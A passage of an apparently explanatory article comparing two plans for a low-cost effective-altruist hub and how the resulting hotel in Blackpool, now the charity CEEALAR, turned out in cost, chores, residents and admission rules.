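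Moving to a low-cost country would have reduced the other expenses too. Commenters on Slate Star Codex posted figures from cost-of-living sites showing prices, including rent, about 42% lower in Blackpool than in London, and about 38% lower in Bucharest than in Blackpool. On those figures, moving from London to Blackpool would save roughly two thirds as much as moving to Bucharest, with no new language to learn. Bruylant was right that the cheapest places are abroad, but he underrated the point made by the commenter with the Victorian mansion.

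The two plans also differed over who would do the chores. Colbourn wanted a paid manager to do the shopping, cooking and cleaning so that guests could concentrate on their projects. One commenter doubted that a single manager could cope with 17 people. Another, who had lived in a communal house of similar size, replied that a cooking rota had worked fine there. The problem, this commenter said, was that "great people tended to find new opportunities and move on", while less impressive ones stayed as long as they could. Bruylant's six-month stays would probably have limited this better than Colbourn's two years, if the organizers had enforced them.

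The hotel still operates, now as a charity called CEEALAR. According to CEEALAR, it houses about 15 to 20 people at a time, for less than £1,100 each per month. This cost is up to about twice Colbourn's original estimate. The number of residents is within the range at which Bruylant expected a hub to start attracting others. Anyone who wants to stay for more than 30 days has to convince a committee that their work would do at least as much good as giving the cost of the stay to GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people.

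So effective altruists were willing to live in a cheap, out-of-the-way place if someone else paid for it. The hotel doesn't show whether Bruylant's programme of mentors and mutual training would have made them more capable, because Colbourn mostly left guests to their own work.

The "Eric B" account on LessWrong lists only comments by Bruylant from the Arbital period, and no posts. The sources consulted do not document any later work by him.
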